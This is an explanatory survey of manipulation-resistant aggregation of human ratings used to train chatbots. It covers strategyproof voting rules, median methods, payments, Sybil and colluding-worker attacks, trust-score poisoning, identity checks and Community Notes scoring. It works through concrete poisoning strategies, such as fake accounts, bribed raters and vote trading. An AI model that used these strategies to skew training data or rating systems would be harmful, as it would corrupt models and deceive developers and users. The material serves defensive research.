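The proof rests on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. If at least three options can win, every deterministic strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one fixed voter. The proof applies this to training by turning each candidate in an arbitrary election into an answer with its own feature. Each rater has a weight of 1 on their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 on their second choice, and almost zero on the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always pick one fixed rater's favourite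 or only choose between two fixed answers.

Neither rule is acceptable. Everybody may find both answers in the fixed pair worthless. The dictator's favourite may be worthless to the other 199 raters, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictatorship then produces an average utility of 1/200 when nearly 1 was available. Drawing the dictator at random doesn't help in the worst case. Each rater might have a favourite answer that nobody else values, while all of them share the same close second choice. The chatbot then gives an answer that only one rater values, whichever rater is drawn.

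More ratings can't improve this figure, because the argument holds even if the developer knows every reported weight exactly. However, the figure is a worst case. Raters who largely agree would lose little under a dictatorship, and a majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two possible answers.

Asking for a ranking instead of a winner doesn't avoid the problem. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, supposes that voters want the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. With five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule can treat all voters alike and also respect every unanimous preference. A computer search supplied the core of the proof, and a proof assistant checked it. Lederer also finds that, for the family of rules that includes Borda's, there is no upper limit on the ratio of what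 a voter can get by lying to what they get by being honest. The gain behind a large ratio can be small, because the ratio becomes infinite as soon as a voter who would get nothing by being honest can gain agreement on a single pair by lying.

### The median on a line

The impossibility theorem allows people to rank the options in any order, but preferences are often more regular. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the case in which each person has a favourite point, such as a site for a library or a temperature for a classroom, and wants the outcome as close to it as possible. When the points lie on a line, choosing the median of the reported points is strategyproof.

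Suppose five raters' ideal levels of reassurance are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The mean is 0.2, but the last rater can move it to their ideal of 0.8 by reporting 3.8. The median is 0.1, and the same report leaves it unchanged because the last rater was already above it. They can change the median only by reporting a value below 0.1, which moves it further from their ideal.

The best level for the worst-off rater is the midpoint of the two extremes, 0.3. The last rater can also drag this to 0.8 by reporting 1.8. Chan and colleagues note that the median's largest distance from any rater is at most twice the smallest achievable, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller factor. Here the median's largest distance is 0.7, and the smallest achievable is 0.5.

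With several features, the natural extension is to take the median of each one separately. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proves that with at least three people, no strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a better worst case. Together with an earlier bound, this means that the chosen point's total distance from people's favourite points is at most about 1.55 times the minimum.

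Jia's paper also shows that a strategyproof rule isn't necessarily robust. Taking the smallest reported number is strategyproof because the lowest rater already gets their favourite point, and anyone else can only lower the result, which moves it further from what they want. But a vandal can make the result −1,000 by reporting that number. Strategyproofness protects the outcome only from people whose goals fit the assumed pattern. To exclude the minimum, Jia separately requires bounded individual influence, meaning one person can't push the outcome arbitrarily far while the other reports stay fixed.

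### The pessimistic median, step by step

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to preference training in a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which starts from maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs).

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence region that probably contains the weights the rater reported.
3. Pick one point from every region and take the median of each feature's weights. Collect all the medians that such picks can produce.
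4. Score each possible chatbot by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it, and choose the chatbot with the highest score.

The last step is a worst-case choice, as in DRO, but the median has already limited one rater's influence. The worst case covers uncertainty about what each rater reported, but not populations that give an unusual rater more weight.

As before, the method requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It also requires that the developer can set each of the chatbot's features independently, so that any level of warnings is possible at any length, for example. The best chatbot then has every feature with a positive weight at its maximum and every feature with a negative weight at its minimum. Only the sign of each median matters, so a majority vote decides each feature, and someone who mildly likes warnings gains nothing by claiming to adore them.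 The voting problems behind the $1/k$ result don't meet the independence condition, because choosing one answer excludes all the others. Real chatbots may not meet it either, since adding warnings makes an answer longer.

If raters could report their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof. Estimation from comparisons weakens this to

$$\text{gain from lying}\ \le\ C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

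with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa_i$ is small when rater $i$'s pairs are informative about every chatbot that training might produce. With ten features and 50 comparisons per rater, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.45, and reducing it to 0.045 takes 5,000 comparisons each. The raters can't affect $\kappa_i$, but only because the developer chooses the pairs. A platform that lets people decide what to rate loses that protection.

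The remaining incentive to lie is fairly harmless. A rater who slightly likes a feature might get a negative estimated weight for it by chance, and exaggerating makes this less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a rater's best strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, and that exaggerating in the true direction doesn't worsen their bound on welfare loss.

That bound has two parts. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, they are

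$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}\;+\;k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Adding raters shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. With 200 raters and ten features, each rater would have to supply about 40 million comparisons to reduce the second part to 0.1. The factor $k$ may be an artefact of the proof, which replaces the raters' estimates one at a time and adds up the errors.

The first part has a more serious problem. It relies on the median approaching the mean as more raters join, which happens when opinions are symmetric but not when they are skewed. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of −0.1 on warnings about blood thinners, which they find slightly tedious, and 40% have a weight of 0.8 because they take the drug. The mean is 0.26, so the warnings would raise social welfare. But the median is −0.1 however many raters there are, so the chatbot leaves the warnings out. The median is robust to exaggeration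 because it doesn't take into account how strongly people feel, so it treats the patients the same as someone who is only pretending to care.

### Charging people for their influence

If a claim to care a great deal costs money, strong feelings can count again. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine several hospitals that share the cost of one customised model. Without payments, a hospital that sees some value in every answer, but not equal value, can always do better by understating the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group for the loss it imposes on the rest:

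$$\text{payment}_i=\big(\text{others' total if } i \text{ were absent}\big)-\big(\text{others' total now}\big)$$

In training, both totals also include the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this example leaves it out. Suppose the three groups from the worst-group example are equal in size and we choose the policy with the highest total. Honest reports favour A by 2.1 to 1.9. Group 3 pays nothing, since the other two groups would have chosen A without it. If group 3 instead reports 0.1 for A, B wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The other groups' total falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so group 3 pays 0.5 for an improvement worth 0.3.

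Sun and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 models of 7 billion parameters and two groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other funny ones. In a second version, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries of high overall quality. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate its disagreement with the other group. Both lies produced a model the group liked better, but in every case the payment more than cancelled the gain. To keep costs down, they chose among ready-made blends of models instead of training a new one for each report.

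The full scheme takes a lot of compute, because calculating each group's payment requires training a model without that group. With 200 raters, that means 200 extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest either using checkpoints saved during the main run instead, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can make some payments negative. The scheme also needs an objective that is a sum over groups, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF.

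Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and for ordinary raters that seems right. Hospitals might agree to be charged for their influence over a shared model, but raters expect the developer to pay them, and few would put a price on the tone of a chatbot's answers.

A developer could instead train the aggregation rule itself, with a penalty on regret, the most that anyone could gain by lying. An and Du caution that the search for the best lie often fails to find it, so a rule may look strategyproof in training and then fail when a labeler finds a better lie.

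### Coalitions and false names

These guarantees all assume that one person acts alone through one account. Protection against groups and against extra accounts requires stronger properties, and the median on a line protects only against groups.

| Property | Who may lie | Median on a line |
|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | One person with one account | Yes |
| Group strategyproof | Several people, if every one of them gains | Yes |
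| False-name-proof | One person with any number of accounts | No |

A coalition can't gain by misreporting on a line because the people who want a higher result are already above the median. To raise it, they would need help from someone at or below it, who would be worse off for helping. A bribe can make up for that loss. If the supplement maker pays the rater at 0 to report 0.8, the median of the five reports rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

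With several features, raters can also trade votes. Suppose three raters each have a weight of 3 on a different feature and −1 on the other two. The pessimistic median would turn all three features down, because each has two opponents. If the raters agree to praise all three features, all three go up and each rater gains. The deal would still succeed if two more raters hated all three features. An and Du list robustness to coalitions among their open problems and ask for attack models with realistic limits on a coalition's size and information.

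A rater who opens extra accounts can control the median even on a line. If the rater at 0.8 opens four more accounts and reports 0.8 from each, five of the nine reports are 0.8, so the median is 0.8. Fewer than half of the reports are false, so the median is still below its breakdown point. But this guarantees only that the median stays within the range of honest opinion, and 0.8, the value the attacker wanted, is the top of that range.

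A group can also avoid the payments by using false names. Suppose group 3 poses as two groups, each reporting 0 for A and 1 for B. B now wins 3.0 to 1.5. If either fake group were absent, B would still win 2.0 to 1.5, so neither changes the outcome on its own and neither pays anything.

*False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019) studies rules that withstand this. One of them, the target rule, fixes a default point in advance and chooses the point closest to it within the range of the reports. With a default of 0, the five raters get 0, and a thousand extra accounts at 0.8 change nothing. But a thousand real people at 0.8 wouldn't change it either, as long as one person reports −0.2. More generally, Todo and colleagues show that, in their setting, any rule that resists false names and never picks an outcome that everyone would agree to improve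 can be replaced by an equally good one that ignores how many people hold each view.

Their result assumes that each person has a single point and wants the outcome to be either as close to it or as far from it as possible. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (2020) considers participants who each control several locations. If the rule cannot tell which locations belong to the same participant, it is strategyproof only if it returns the same outcome whatever anyone reports. A developer who wants the number of raters to affect the outcome therefore has to find out which accounts share an owner, or make extra accounts not worth creating.

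## Fake and colluding workers on crowdsourcing platforms

Crowdsourcing platforms pay people to do small tasks such as rating answers, and often have little information about them beyond an account name and a work history. A developer who collects ratings this way can check workers' identities or judge the accounts by their ratings. Judging by ratings is cheaper, but attackers can choose ratings that make them look trustworthy.

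### One actor, many accounts

Douceur (2002) explained in *The Sybil Attack* why a system can't reliably count its participants without some check on identity. The paper concerns computer networks that store copies of a file with several strangers in case one of them fails. Five copies offer no protection if one machine is posing as all five strangers, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

Participants in such a network know one another only through messages. Without a trusted authority, the only direct way to show that two accounts have different owners is to set a task that one owner couldn't do alone. Douceur proved that this gives weak protection. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the checks take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources and pass as any number of participants.

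Letting existing accounts vouch for new ones has similar problems. If a platform accepts anyone with three sponsors, an attacker who gets three accounts in can sponsor as many more as they like. If sponsors run their checks at different times, even an attacker with resources for only one account can gain several by giving each group of sponsors a different name. With 190 honest raters and ten sponsors per newcomer, the attacker can gain 19 accounts this way.

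Time is the scarce resource for raters, but one person can use ten accounts on ten different evenings. The developer could make this harder by requiring all 200 accounts to work during the same hour, but few raters would put up with that, and a language model can fill in ratings for many accounts at once.

If each attacker runs $g$ accounts, a defence that tolerates a share $\varphi$ of bad accounts therefore tolerates only a share of about $\varphi/g$ of bad people. Suppose the supplement maker runs ten of the 200 accounts. A defence that can handle 5% bad accounts is then at its limit with one bad person among 191, or about 0.5%. The attacker can exceed that limit by opening one more account.

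Many platforms rely on identity checks carried out by others, such as phone companies or banks. Douceur warns that unrelated changes can undo this protection. For example, one file-storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which were hard to fake because they were centrally allocated. A proposed privacy feature would have removed much of that central allocation.

### A few trusted ratings against a dishonest majority

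A developer who can't keep fake accounts out can still use information that the attackers don't control. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a limited number of the platform's own ratings can be enough to find the best items, even when most raters are dishonest.

Suppose raters score single answers from 0 to 1 instead of comparing pairs. The scores form a matrix with a row for each rater and a column for each answer, mostly empty because each rater sees only a few answers. At least a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning their scores match the platform's judgment on average and their errors are independent. The rest may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The platform wants to find the top fraction $\beta$ of the answers.

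When $\alpha$ is below one half, no method can identify the best answers from the matrix alone. If 80 of 200 raters are honest, the attacker can create another 80 who copy the honest pattern of ratings but shuffle the answers, so that they rate the reassuring answer exactly as highly as the honest raters rate the cautious one. Members of each group agree with one another equally well, so the ratings don't show which group is honest.

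But only a few groups can be that large. If reliable raters make up 40% of the accounts, there is room for at most two separate groups of that size, and if they make up 10%, for at most ten. The platform can test them all against a sample of its own ratings. The method works like this:

1. Assign answers to raters at random, with a cap on the ratings per rater and per answer. This stops an attacker from sending every account to the same question.
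2. Estimate each rater's list of top answers, including answers that the rater never saw. The lists have to fit the recorded scores while following only a few distinct patterns. (Formally, the method limits the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.) All lists have the same maximum length, so a spammer who gives half of the answers top marks gains no advantage over more selective raters.
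3. Once the raters have finished, have the platform rate a random sample of answers itself.
4. Keep the share $\alpha$ of lists that best match the platform's ratings, average them, and choose the final answers from that average.

The second step is needed because two raters will almost never have scored the same answers, so the platform can't compare them directly.

In the theorem, $\epsilon$ is the loss of quality that the platform will accept, not a share of false data. When there are as many answers as raters, the required number of ratings is, up to constants,

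$$\text{per rater: } \frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}\qquad\qquad \text{by the platform: } \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

Then, with probability at least 99%, the chosen answers are on average at most $\epsilon$ worse than the true best ones. The table shows how halving one quantity changes the workload.

| Halved quantity | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the platform |
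|---|---|---|
| Share of reliable raters, $\alpha$ | 8 times as many | Slightly more |
| Share of answers wanted, $\beta$ | Twice as many | About twice as many |
| Accepted loss of quality, $\epsilon$ | 16 times as many | About 4 times as many |

Surprisingly, neither the platform's workload nor each rater's grows with the number of raters, but both can still be large. If 40% of raters are reliable, the goal is to find the best half of the answers, and a loss of 0.2 is acceptable, the formulas give about 160 ratings by the platform and about 20,000 by each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think the second figure is probably far from optimal, and the rate they hope for would reduce it to about 57.

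Extra fake accounts also increase the number of ratings required from each rater, because they lower $\alpha$. In the general version of the theorem, this number is also proportional to the number of answers divided by the number of raters. If an attacker quadruples the number of accounts while the honest raters and the answers stay the same, the combined effect is a 16-fold increase in the ratings required per account.

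The guarantee also depends on defining reliable raters as those who rank the answers in roughly the same order as the platform, even if they are harsher or more lenient. If a medical student supplies the platform's own ratings, patients who prefer plain explanations may look unreliable, and the method will then discard their lists. The method protects against false ratings by tying the result to the platform's preferences, so it can't correct for a difference between those preferences and what users want.

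*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) reached a similar conclusion for tasks with fixed categories, such as labelling an answer safe or unsafe. If honest workers make independent errors, the rates at which they agree follow a simple mathematical structure. The method uses this structure to split the workers into two groups, but the developer needs either one trusted worker or an honest majority to tell which group is honest. The method then merges the suspect group's labels into one label per item and counts it as one extra worker's, so ten colluding accounts would share a single vote. The theory assumes, however, that the attackers can't see the honest workers' answers.

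### Trust scores that attackers can earn

Without trusted ratings, platforms often give more weight to workers who usually agree with everyone else. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked two methods of this kind. One of them, CRH, starts with equal weights and averages the workers' values for each item. It then gives worker $u$ the weight

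$$w_u=\log\frac{\text{all workers' total squared distance from the averages}}{\text{worker } u\text{'s squared distance from the averages}}$$

and repeats both steps until the results settle. A worker who accounts for 10% of the total distance gets a weight of 2.3, and one who accounts for 1% gets 4.6.

An attacker can therefore earn weight by agreeing with the honest workers wherever a lie would achieve little, then use that weight on the items it wants to change. Fang and colleagues searched by computer for the most damaging false values, keeping them within the range of the honest ones to avoid standing out. In one dataset, 38 workers had scored the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100. Adding four false workers, about 10% of the total, typically changed the CRH results for the targeted texts by about 10 points (a mean squared change of 93.69). In tests where 20% of the workers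 were false, they ended up with higher trust weights than the honest ones.

Fang and colleagues' first defence combines trust weights with a median. For each item, it sorts the workers by the value they gave, divides them into four or five groups, takes the weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. Exaggerated values fall in the groups at either end, where they have little effect on the median. The defence reduced errors substantially, but false workers still had some influence. On a set of temperature forecasts with 30% false workers, the mean squared error was 14.57, which is a root-mean-square error of nearly 4 degrees.

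The second defence removes the workers whose departure would change the results most. It did better in the tests, but the platform had to know how many workers were malicious. This defence might also remove an honest specialist whose unusual answers are right.

The supplement maker could use the same strategy with preference labels. Its ten accounts can give textbook answers about every other drug and lie only about the supplement, so their overall agreement with honest raters stays high.

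### Screening for consistency

Another common check is whether raters agree with themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this consistency in two collections of human ratings and found that filtering by it changes more than the noise level.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance of random samples of the same size from all of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across themes. The researchers treated lower ratios as a sign of more stable preferences.

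The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. In a more detailed account of the simulation, which drew five annotators at a time, 17 verdicts flipped when only the consistent half remained and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% may therefore combine the two filters. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether such filtering leads to a better trained model is still an open question.

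Some ratings seem to carry no information. In the other dataset, PRISM, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Other inconsistencies are easier to defend. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The annotators didn't fall into distinct good and bad groups, and personal characteristics barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so any cutoff for consistency will exclude many ordinary people.

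The variance measure can also penalize annotators for careful judgment. Someone who rates five requests about drugs at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because some are more dangerous than others, has a high variance within that theme. An account that rates all five at 5 has no variance within the theme, and it gets a perfect consistency score if its ratings vary across other themes.

Coordinated accounts can pass repeated questions just as easily, because a script can store its earlier answers, but honest raters may not do as well. Suppose each honest rater picks the cautious answer on a given pair with a probability of 73%, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1. The chance of picking the same answer twice is $0.73^2+0.27^2$, or about 61%. If the developer repeats three such pairs and excludes everyone who changes an answer, only 22% of the honest raters remain, or about 42 of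 the original 190. All ten fake accounts also remain, so the fake share rises from 5% to 19%. If the developer allows one changed answer, the fake share still rises to 7%.

More repeats would measure honest raters better, but they take up the raters' time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items and say that a reliable score for one annotator takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. For a rater with 50 comparisons, repeating 5% to 8% gives about three or four repeats, while 15 to 20 repeats would take up 30% to 40% of the work.

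Questions with known answers catch people who click at random, but an attacker who knows the right answers can still answer correctly. Steinhardt and colleagues add that many open-ended tasks have several equally good answers, so there is no single correct answer to check against.

### Checking identities at the door

If behaviour can't separate fake accounts from real people, a trusted authority can limit each person to one account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by such an authority as the most commonly cited defence and the only one that could eliminate the problem. It also notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that nobody gets two certificates. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

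Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) measured what an identity check adds to robust statistics in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own records and sends only the parameters to a server, which combines them. An attacker who poses as several hospitals can steer the combined model, much as fake raters can steer a chatbot.

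The researchers divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Up to 15 fake hospitals took part from the tenth round of training onward. In the most realistic attack, the fake hospitals trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The table shows the model's AUC, which is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

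| Defence | 5 fake hospitals (33%) | 10 fake hospitals (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median of each parameter | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum (picks the update closest to its neighbours) | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold (discounts similar participants) | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check with plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum worked while the fakes were a minority but failed once they made up half of the participants. The trimmed mean and Krum failed even though Tertulino and colleagues had set them for the actual number of fakes, within the limits each rule allows. All three also failed at 50% and 60% in a cruder attack, where every fake sent the same random numbers. However, Krum still reached 0.897 at 50% when each fake added a large amount of its own noise, because the fakes were then too far apart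 to look like a group.

FoolsGold withstood the reversed outcomes because fakes with the same goal send similar updates. But just five fakes defeated it by adding noise. Their updates resembled one another less than the honest hospitals' did, so FoolsGold discounted the honest hospitals. The fakes' share of the total weight rose from about a third to all of it within 16 rounds, and the AUC fell to 0.464. A chatbot developer who penalises agreement between raters runs the same risk, because medical students who have read the same textbook may agree more closely than ten accounts told to vary their answers.

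The identity check, by contrast, ignores the content of the updates. A licensing board or health ministry verifies each hospital and signs a digital credential, and a shared registry rejects any update without one. During training, the registry rejected all 15,785 submissions from fake hospitals, and the model performed as well as it had without an attack, even when 60% of the hospitals trying to take part were fake. This result follows from the design as long as the issuer is honest and the software works. An attacker has to deceive or corrupt the issuer, which is harder than generating another account.

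The identity check does not protect against a real hospital that lies. With the check and plain averaging, the average AUC fell to 0.746 when the largest hospital reversed its own outcomes, and to 0.411 when the two largest did. Replacing plain averaging with the median brought both figures back to about 0.89. Both defences are needed because the identity check keeps attackers from creating a majority, while the median limits what a dishonest minority can do.

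The first half of this combination is harder to obtain for chatbot ratings. A country has relatively few hospitals, and they already have licences, but raters may number in the thousands, live in many countries and have good reasons to stay anonymous. The attacks in the study also aimed to make the whole model worse. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this understates how vulnerable robust rules are to optimised attacks, which can succeed even when the attackers are a minority.

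Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each human one vote, regardless of their resources. If such a scheme worked perfectly, the share of bad accounts would equal the share of bad people. Even then, a supplement maker could pay ten real people for favorable ratings, and a verified person could rent out their account or let a language model do the rating.

### Groups of real people

Even when each person has only one account, a small group can manipulate a platform that no individual could manipulate alone. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, analysed how large such a group has to be. In their model, the members agree on a rule for changing their data, and the platform trains a classifier on the changed data mixed with everyone else's. The group might try to make the classifier link a chosen feature with a chosen label.

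Suppose the developer trains a safety filter on 10,000 labelled answers. About 100 honest records mention the supplement's brand, and workers have labelled 80 of them unsafe and 20 safe. If the filter learns the more common label for each feature, a group can reverse its verdict on the brand by adding slightly more than 60 records that mention the brand and are labelled "safe". Any two raters with 50 records each can do this together, but neither can do it alone, so a developer who tests only whether a single account can change the verdict will miss the vulnerability.

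The general condition compares the same quantities. Ignoring sampling error, and for a classifier that follows the frequencies in its data exactly, the group succeeds on a feature if

$$\alpha\,q \;>\; (1-\alpha)\,\Delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the coordinated group's share of the data, not the reliable participants' share, $q$ is the share of the group's records that carry the feature, and $\Delta$ is how far the strongest rival label leads the group's label in everyone else's data. A rare feature has a small $\Delta$, so a tiny group can capture it. A group that targets many features captures them one after another as it grows, because each feature takes a different group size to capture.

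A group can also estimate its chances of success before it acts. Gauthier and colleagues derived guarantees that members can calculate from their pooled data and the total number of participants. Larger groups make better estimates and can choose better strategies, so a group that makes up a given share of participants may be more effective on a large platform than on a small one. A developer therefore can't assume that recruiting more raters makes the same share of colluders less dangerous.

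Groups don't need a single leader, either. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies several groups that try to influence one classifier. The outcome depends on their sizes and how well their goals align. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) likewise models the training data as a mixture of ordinary records and records that each group has edited in its own way. Two supplement makers with the same interest could therefore help each other influence a chatbot without ever making contact, and a developer who searches for accounts with identical behaviour might find neither.

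Coordination can also be useful. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses users of a recommender system who interact with certain content to help a minority instead of following only their own interests. It identifies conditions under which this raises overall welfare without making anyone's recommendations worse. The coordination also improves several common measures of the system's performance. Patients who agree to reward plain explanations might improve a chatbot in the same way. A filter that removes every coordinated group would remove these patients along with the supplement maker, whereas a bridging algorithm favours responses supported by raters who usually disagree.

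## Coordinated raters on Community Notes

The best-known bridging algorithm belongs to Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note publicly only if enough people with different points of view rate it as helpful. Meta built its own version from X's published code, and TikTok and YouTube run similar programmes. X's algorithm corrects for political disagreement among raters, which it infers from their past ratings. Coordinated raters can mislead it because they control those ratings.

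### How a note gets its score

The programme started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", and outside researchers soon pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it. With 1 for a helpful rating and 0 for an unhelpful one, the model predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

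$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's own leniency. The rater's viewpoint $f_u$ and the note's slant $f_n$ are positions on a single scale. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note's intercept, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint can't explain, and it serves as the note's score. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual threshold for display as 0.40.

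The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, using matrix factorisation. It takes a mostly empty table of raters and notes and searches for the values that best reproduce the existing ratings. Raters who have judged the same notes alike end up close together on the scale, which in practice usually matches political orientation. The search also penalises large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports settings in which the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints and slants. The model therefore attributes support to a note's quality only when shared politics can't account for it.

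Once the raters' leniency and viewpoints are known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Plot each rating, minus $\mu$ and $i_u$, against the rater's viewpoint. The slope of the best line is $f_n$, and its height at viewpoint zero is the score. Suppose left-wing raters sit at −0.5 and right-wing raters at 0.5, and $\mu$ and $i_u$ are both 0.17, about their average on X. Without the penalties, the line runs through the average of each group, so

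$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{helpful share on the left}+\text{helpful share on the right}}{2}-0.34$$

Now suppose a minister posts a false unemployment figure. One note calls the minister a liar, and another links to the official statistics.

| Note | Left-wing raters who find it helpful | Right-wing raters who find it helpful | All raters, equal sides | All raters, 90% left-wing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
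| "Liar" | 95% | 5% | 50% | 86% | 0.16 |
| Statistics | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 94.5% | 0.585 |

If the crowd changes from half left-wing to 90% left-wing, the "liar" note passes the old 84% rule even though nobody has changed their mind. Its score stays at 0.16 because the formula doesn't include the size of each group. The penalties make the real score depend a little on the mix. Assuming an average number of ratings, they lower the statistics note's score to 0.51 with equal sides and 0.44 with 90% left-wing raters, but the note still passes in both cases.

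The formula also limits the effect of simply adding fake ratings. If the "liar" note has 1,000 ratings, half from each side, 2,125 fake left-wing accounts would be enough to meet the 84% rule, but they would raise the bridging score only from 0.16 to 0.18. Even a million more couldn't raise it above 0.185, because support on the left can't exceed 100%.

This protection covers only the disagreement that the scale captures. *Community Notes*, an advisory opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives the example of a country with a liberal–conservative divide where contributors mostly rate notes by whether the post supports a particular football star. The algorithm would then bridge fans and non-fans. The Board also warns that two rival majorities may share a prejudice against a minority, so that a misleading note about the minority appears to have support across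 the divide. Both failures can happen when every rater is honest.

### Voting good notes down

Counting each side equally protects the score when the mix of raters changes, but it also lets fewer saboteurs change the result when one side is small. To hide the statistics note, saboteurs have to bring support on the right down from 90% to 53%. If 500 of the 1,000 raters are right-wing, 185 of them have to switch their votes, but if only 100 are right-wing, 37 are enough. MaxMin training has a similar weakness, because its objective doesn't depend on group size either.

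People have tried to coordinate ratings on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The account behind the claim, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, since a displayed note also attracts ordinary raters. But the Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

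Researchers can't measure such campaigns well from real data, because they don't know which raters are sincere or which notes deserve to appear. Truong and colleagues therefore ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. Each rater had a true leniency and viewpoint, and each note a true helpfulness and slant. Raters voted according to the formula the algorithm assumes, plus some noise. The main datasets contained 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly across notes and raters as on X.

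The study's two main measures have different denominators:

$$\text{suppression}=\frac{\text{helpful notes left unpublished}}{\text{all helpful notes}},\qquad \text{pollution}=\frac{\text{unhelpful notes published}}{\text{all published notes}}$$

A note counted as helpful if its true score was above 0.40 and its true slant was between −0.5 and 0.5. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm was very accurate, with suppression of 1.3% and pollution of 7%. With realistically sparse ratings, both rates rose to 30–40%, even without political polarisation or dishonest raters. Suppression passed 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency, and pollution reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarised.

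Honest variation alone can therefore cause many errors in a system designed to handle it. But most of the wrongly published notes in the unpolarised case were almost helpful enough to publish. The average published note was only about 1% less helpful than the average note that deserved publication.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who treated helpful notes as unhelpful and rated everything else honestly. They did this to every helpful note, without coordinating. When bad raters made up about 12% of all raters, suppression and pollution both reached 100%, and the algorithm published no helpful notes. That is a low breaking point compared with a median, which withstands nearly 50% bad data.

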